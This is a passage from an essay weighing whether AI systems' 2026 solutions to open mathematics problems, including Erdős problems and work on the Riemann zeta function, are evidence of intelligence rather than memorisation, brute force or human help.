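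Gilestro uses similar reasoning to argue that we should drop the idea of perfect mimicry. We can't see electrons, but we believe in them because they make a difference to what we observe. If the "essence" that a perfect mimic lacks makes no difference to its behaviour or its inner workings, it explains nothing, and by Ockham's razor we shouldn't assume it exists.

This is a good reason not to believe in a missing essence without an argument for it. But Searle and Feser do have arguments, and these affect the odds someone starts with. If a sceptic begins 99% sure that any competent machine would be a perfect mimic, behaviour will never change her odds between mimicry and intelligence. Only showing that the argument behind the 99% is mistaken can change them. But if a sceptic makes a definite claim about a model's inner workings, researchers can look for what she describes.

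### Open problems in mathematics

A model can't have memorised a solution that nobody had written down, so solving an open problem is unusually good evidence that it didn't just memorise the answer, provided the problem really was open.

Early in 2026 that wasn't always clear. Gilestro describes how a team tried a system built on Google's Gemini on 700 questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and found apparently new solutions to five. In a passage of its paper quoted on Leiter Reports, the team warned that four earlier AI-assisted solutions to Erdős problems had turned out to be in the literature already. Another of the questions had been answered, apparently unknowingly, in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper. The team thought the right expert could easily have solved any of the problems. These results are like the obscure problem in the table, so Quattrociocchi and colleagues were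 right not to treat such proofs as strong evidence of general intelligence. The mathematician Daniel Litt had also told the research group Epoch AI that models hadn't really solved problems that required creativity.

The evidence became much stronger over the following months. On October 6 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. One paper concerns certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. These zeros all lie in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in thin, narrowing regions along the strip's edges. The model proved that there are none in the outer eighth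 of the strip on each side, and a proof checker confirmed the result.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, which has no precedent in the history of science. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's results alone cover 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems.

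Many of these were famous problems that experts had worked on, so it is very unlikely that all the solutions were already in old papers, unnoticed. The models also wrote actual proofs, not just text that sounded like proofs. OpenAI withdrew three of its proofs and repaired fourteen, but 42% of its results came with complete proofs that a computer had checked.

OpenAI might also have publicised a few lucky successes and hidden a huge number of failures. Henry Wilton complained in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that the company hadn't explained how it chose the problems or how often the model failed. Leech and colleagues estimated that it tried about 4,000 problems. Using the invented probabilities for famous problems, we would expect a memoriser to solve 4,000 × 0.0001 = 0.4 of them and a competent model to solve 4,000 × 0.10 = 400. OpenAI's model solved 372,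 or about 234 counting only full solutions. Even with a 1% chance on each problem, a memoriser would solve only about 40.

People might also have supplied the important ideas. Epoch AI counts a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas clearly came from the AI. It rejected one case because a mathematician involved said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the machine's. By this standard, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone, because Alpöge worked on it too. The same goes for the other problems that people solved with heavy use of AI. However, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt to a single agent, which leaves little room for human hints.

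Brute force is also an unlikely explanation. Leech and colleagues report that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, though the result on the zeta function used a different procedure. Three hours is far too little time to find proofs by random trial, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying many cases.

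A critic can still say that the models recombine methods people invented. Leech and colleagues note that the paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison work together. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that the model had used one of his favourite tricks, replacing a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics, in two problems that he thought could not be further apart. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and recalled the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. If finding an unexpected use for a known trick shows intelligence in a mathematician, the same achievement in a machine can't be dismissed as recombination.

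In February a sceptical commenter on Leiter Reports argued that language models can only interpolate, meaning fill in gaps between examples they have seen, and saw no reason to expect original proofs from them. The prediction met Gilestro's demand for a test named in advance that would count for people too, and it failed. The commenter could now say that the proofs were interpolation, but another commenter had pointed out that in a space with as many dimensions as a language model uses, almost every new input lies outside the range of the examples. And if "interpolation" includes proving theorems that experts had failed to prove for decades, calling the proofs interpolation doesn't show that a model lacks intelligence.

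The proofs show depth more than breadth. In mathematics, a computer can check whether an answer is right, and the problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, which isn't true of many other questions. On Leiter Reports, the philosopher Brian Leiter said that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. He thinks this is because politics or social policy sometimes influences judges, but they leave such reasons out of their written opinions, so a model can't learn them from the text. Another commenter replied that this shows ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence. A clever student who had read only the published opinions would probably make the same mistakes.
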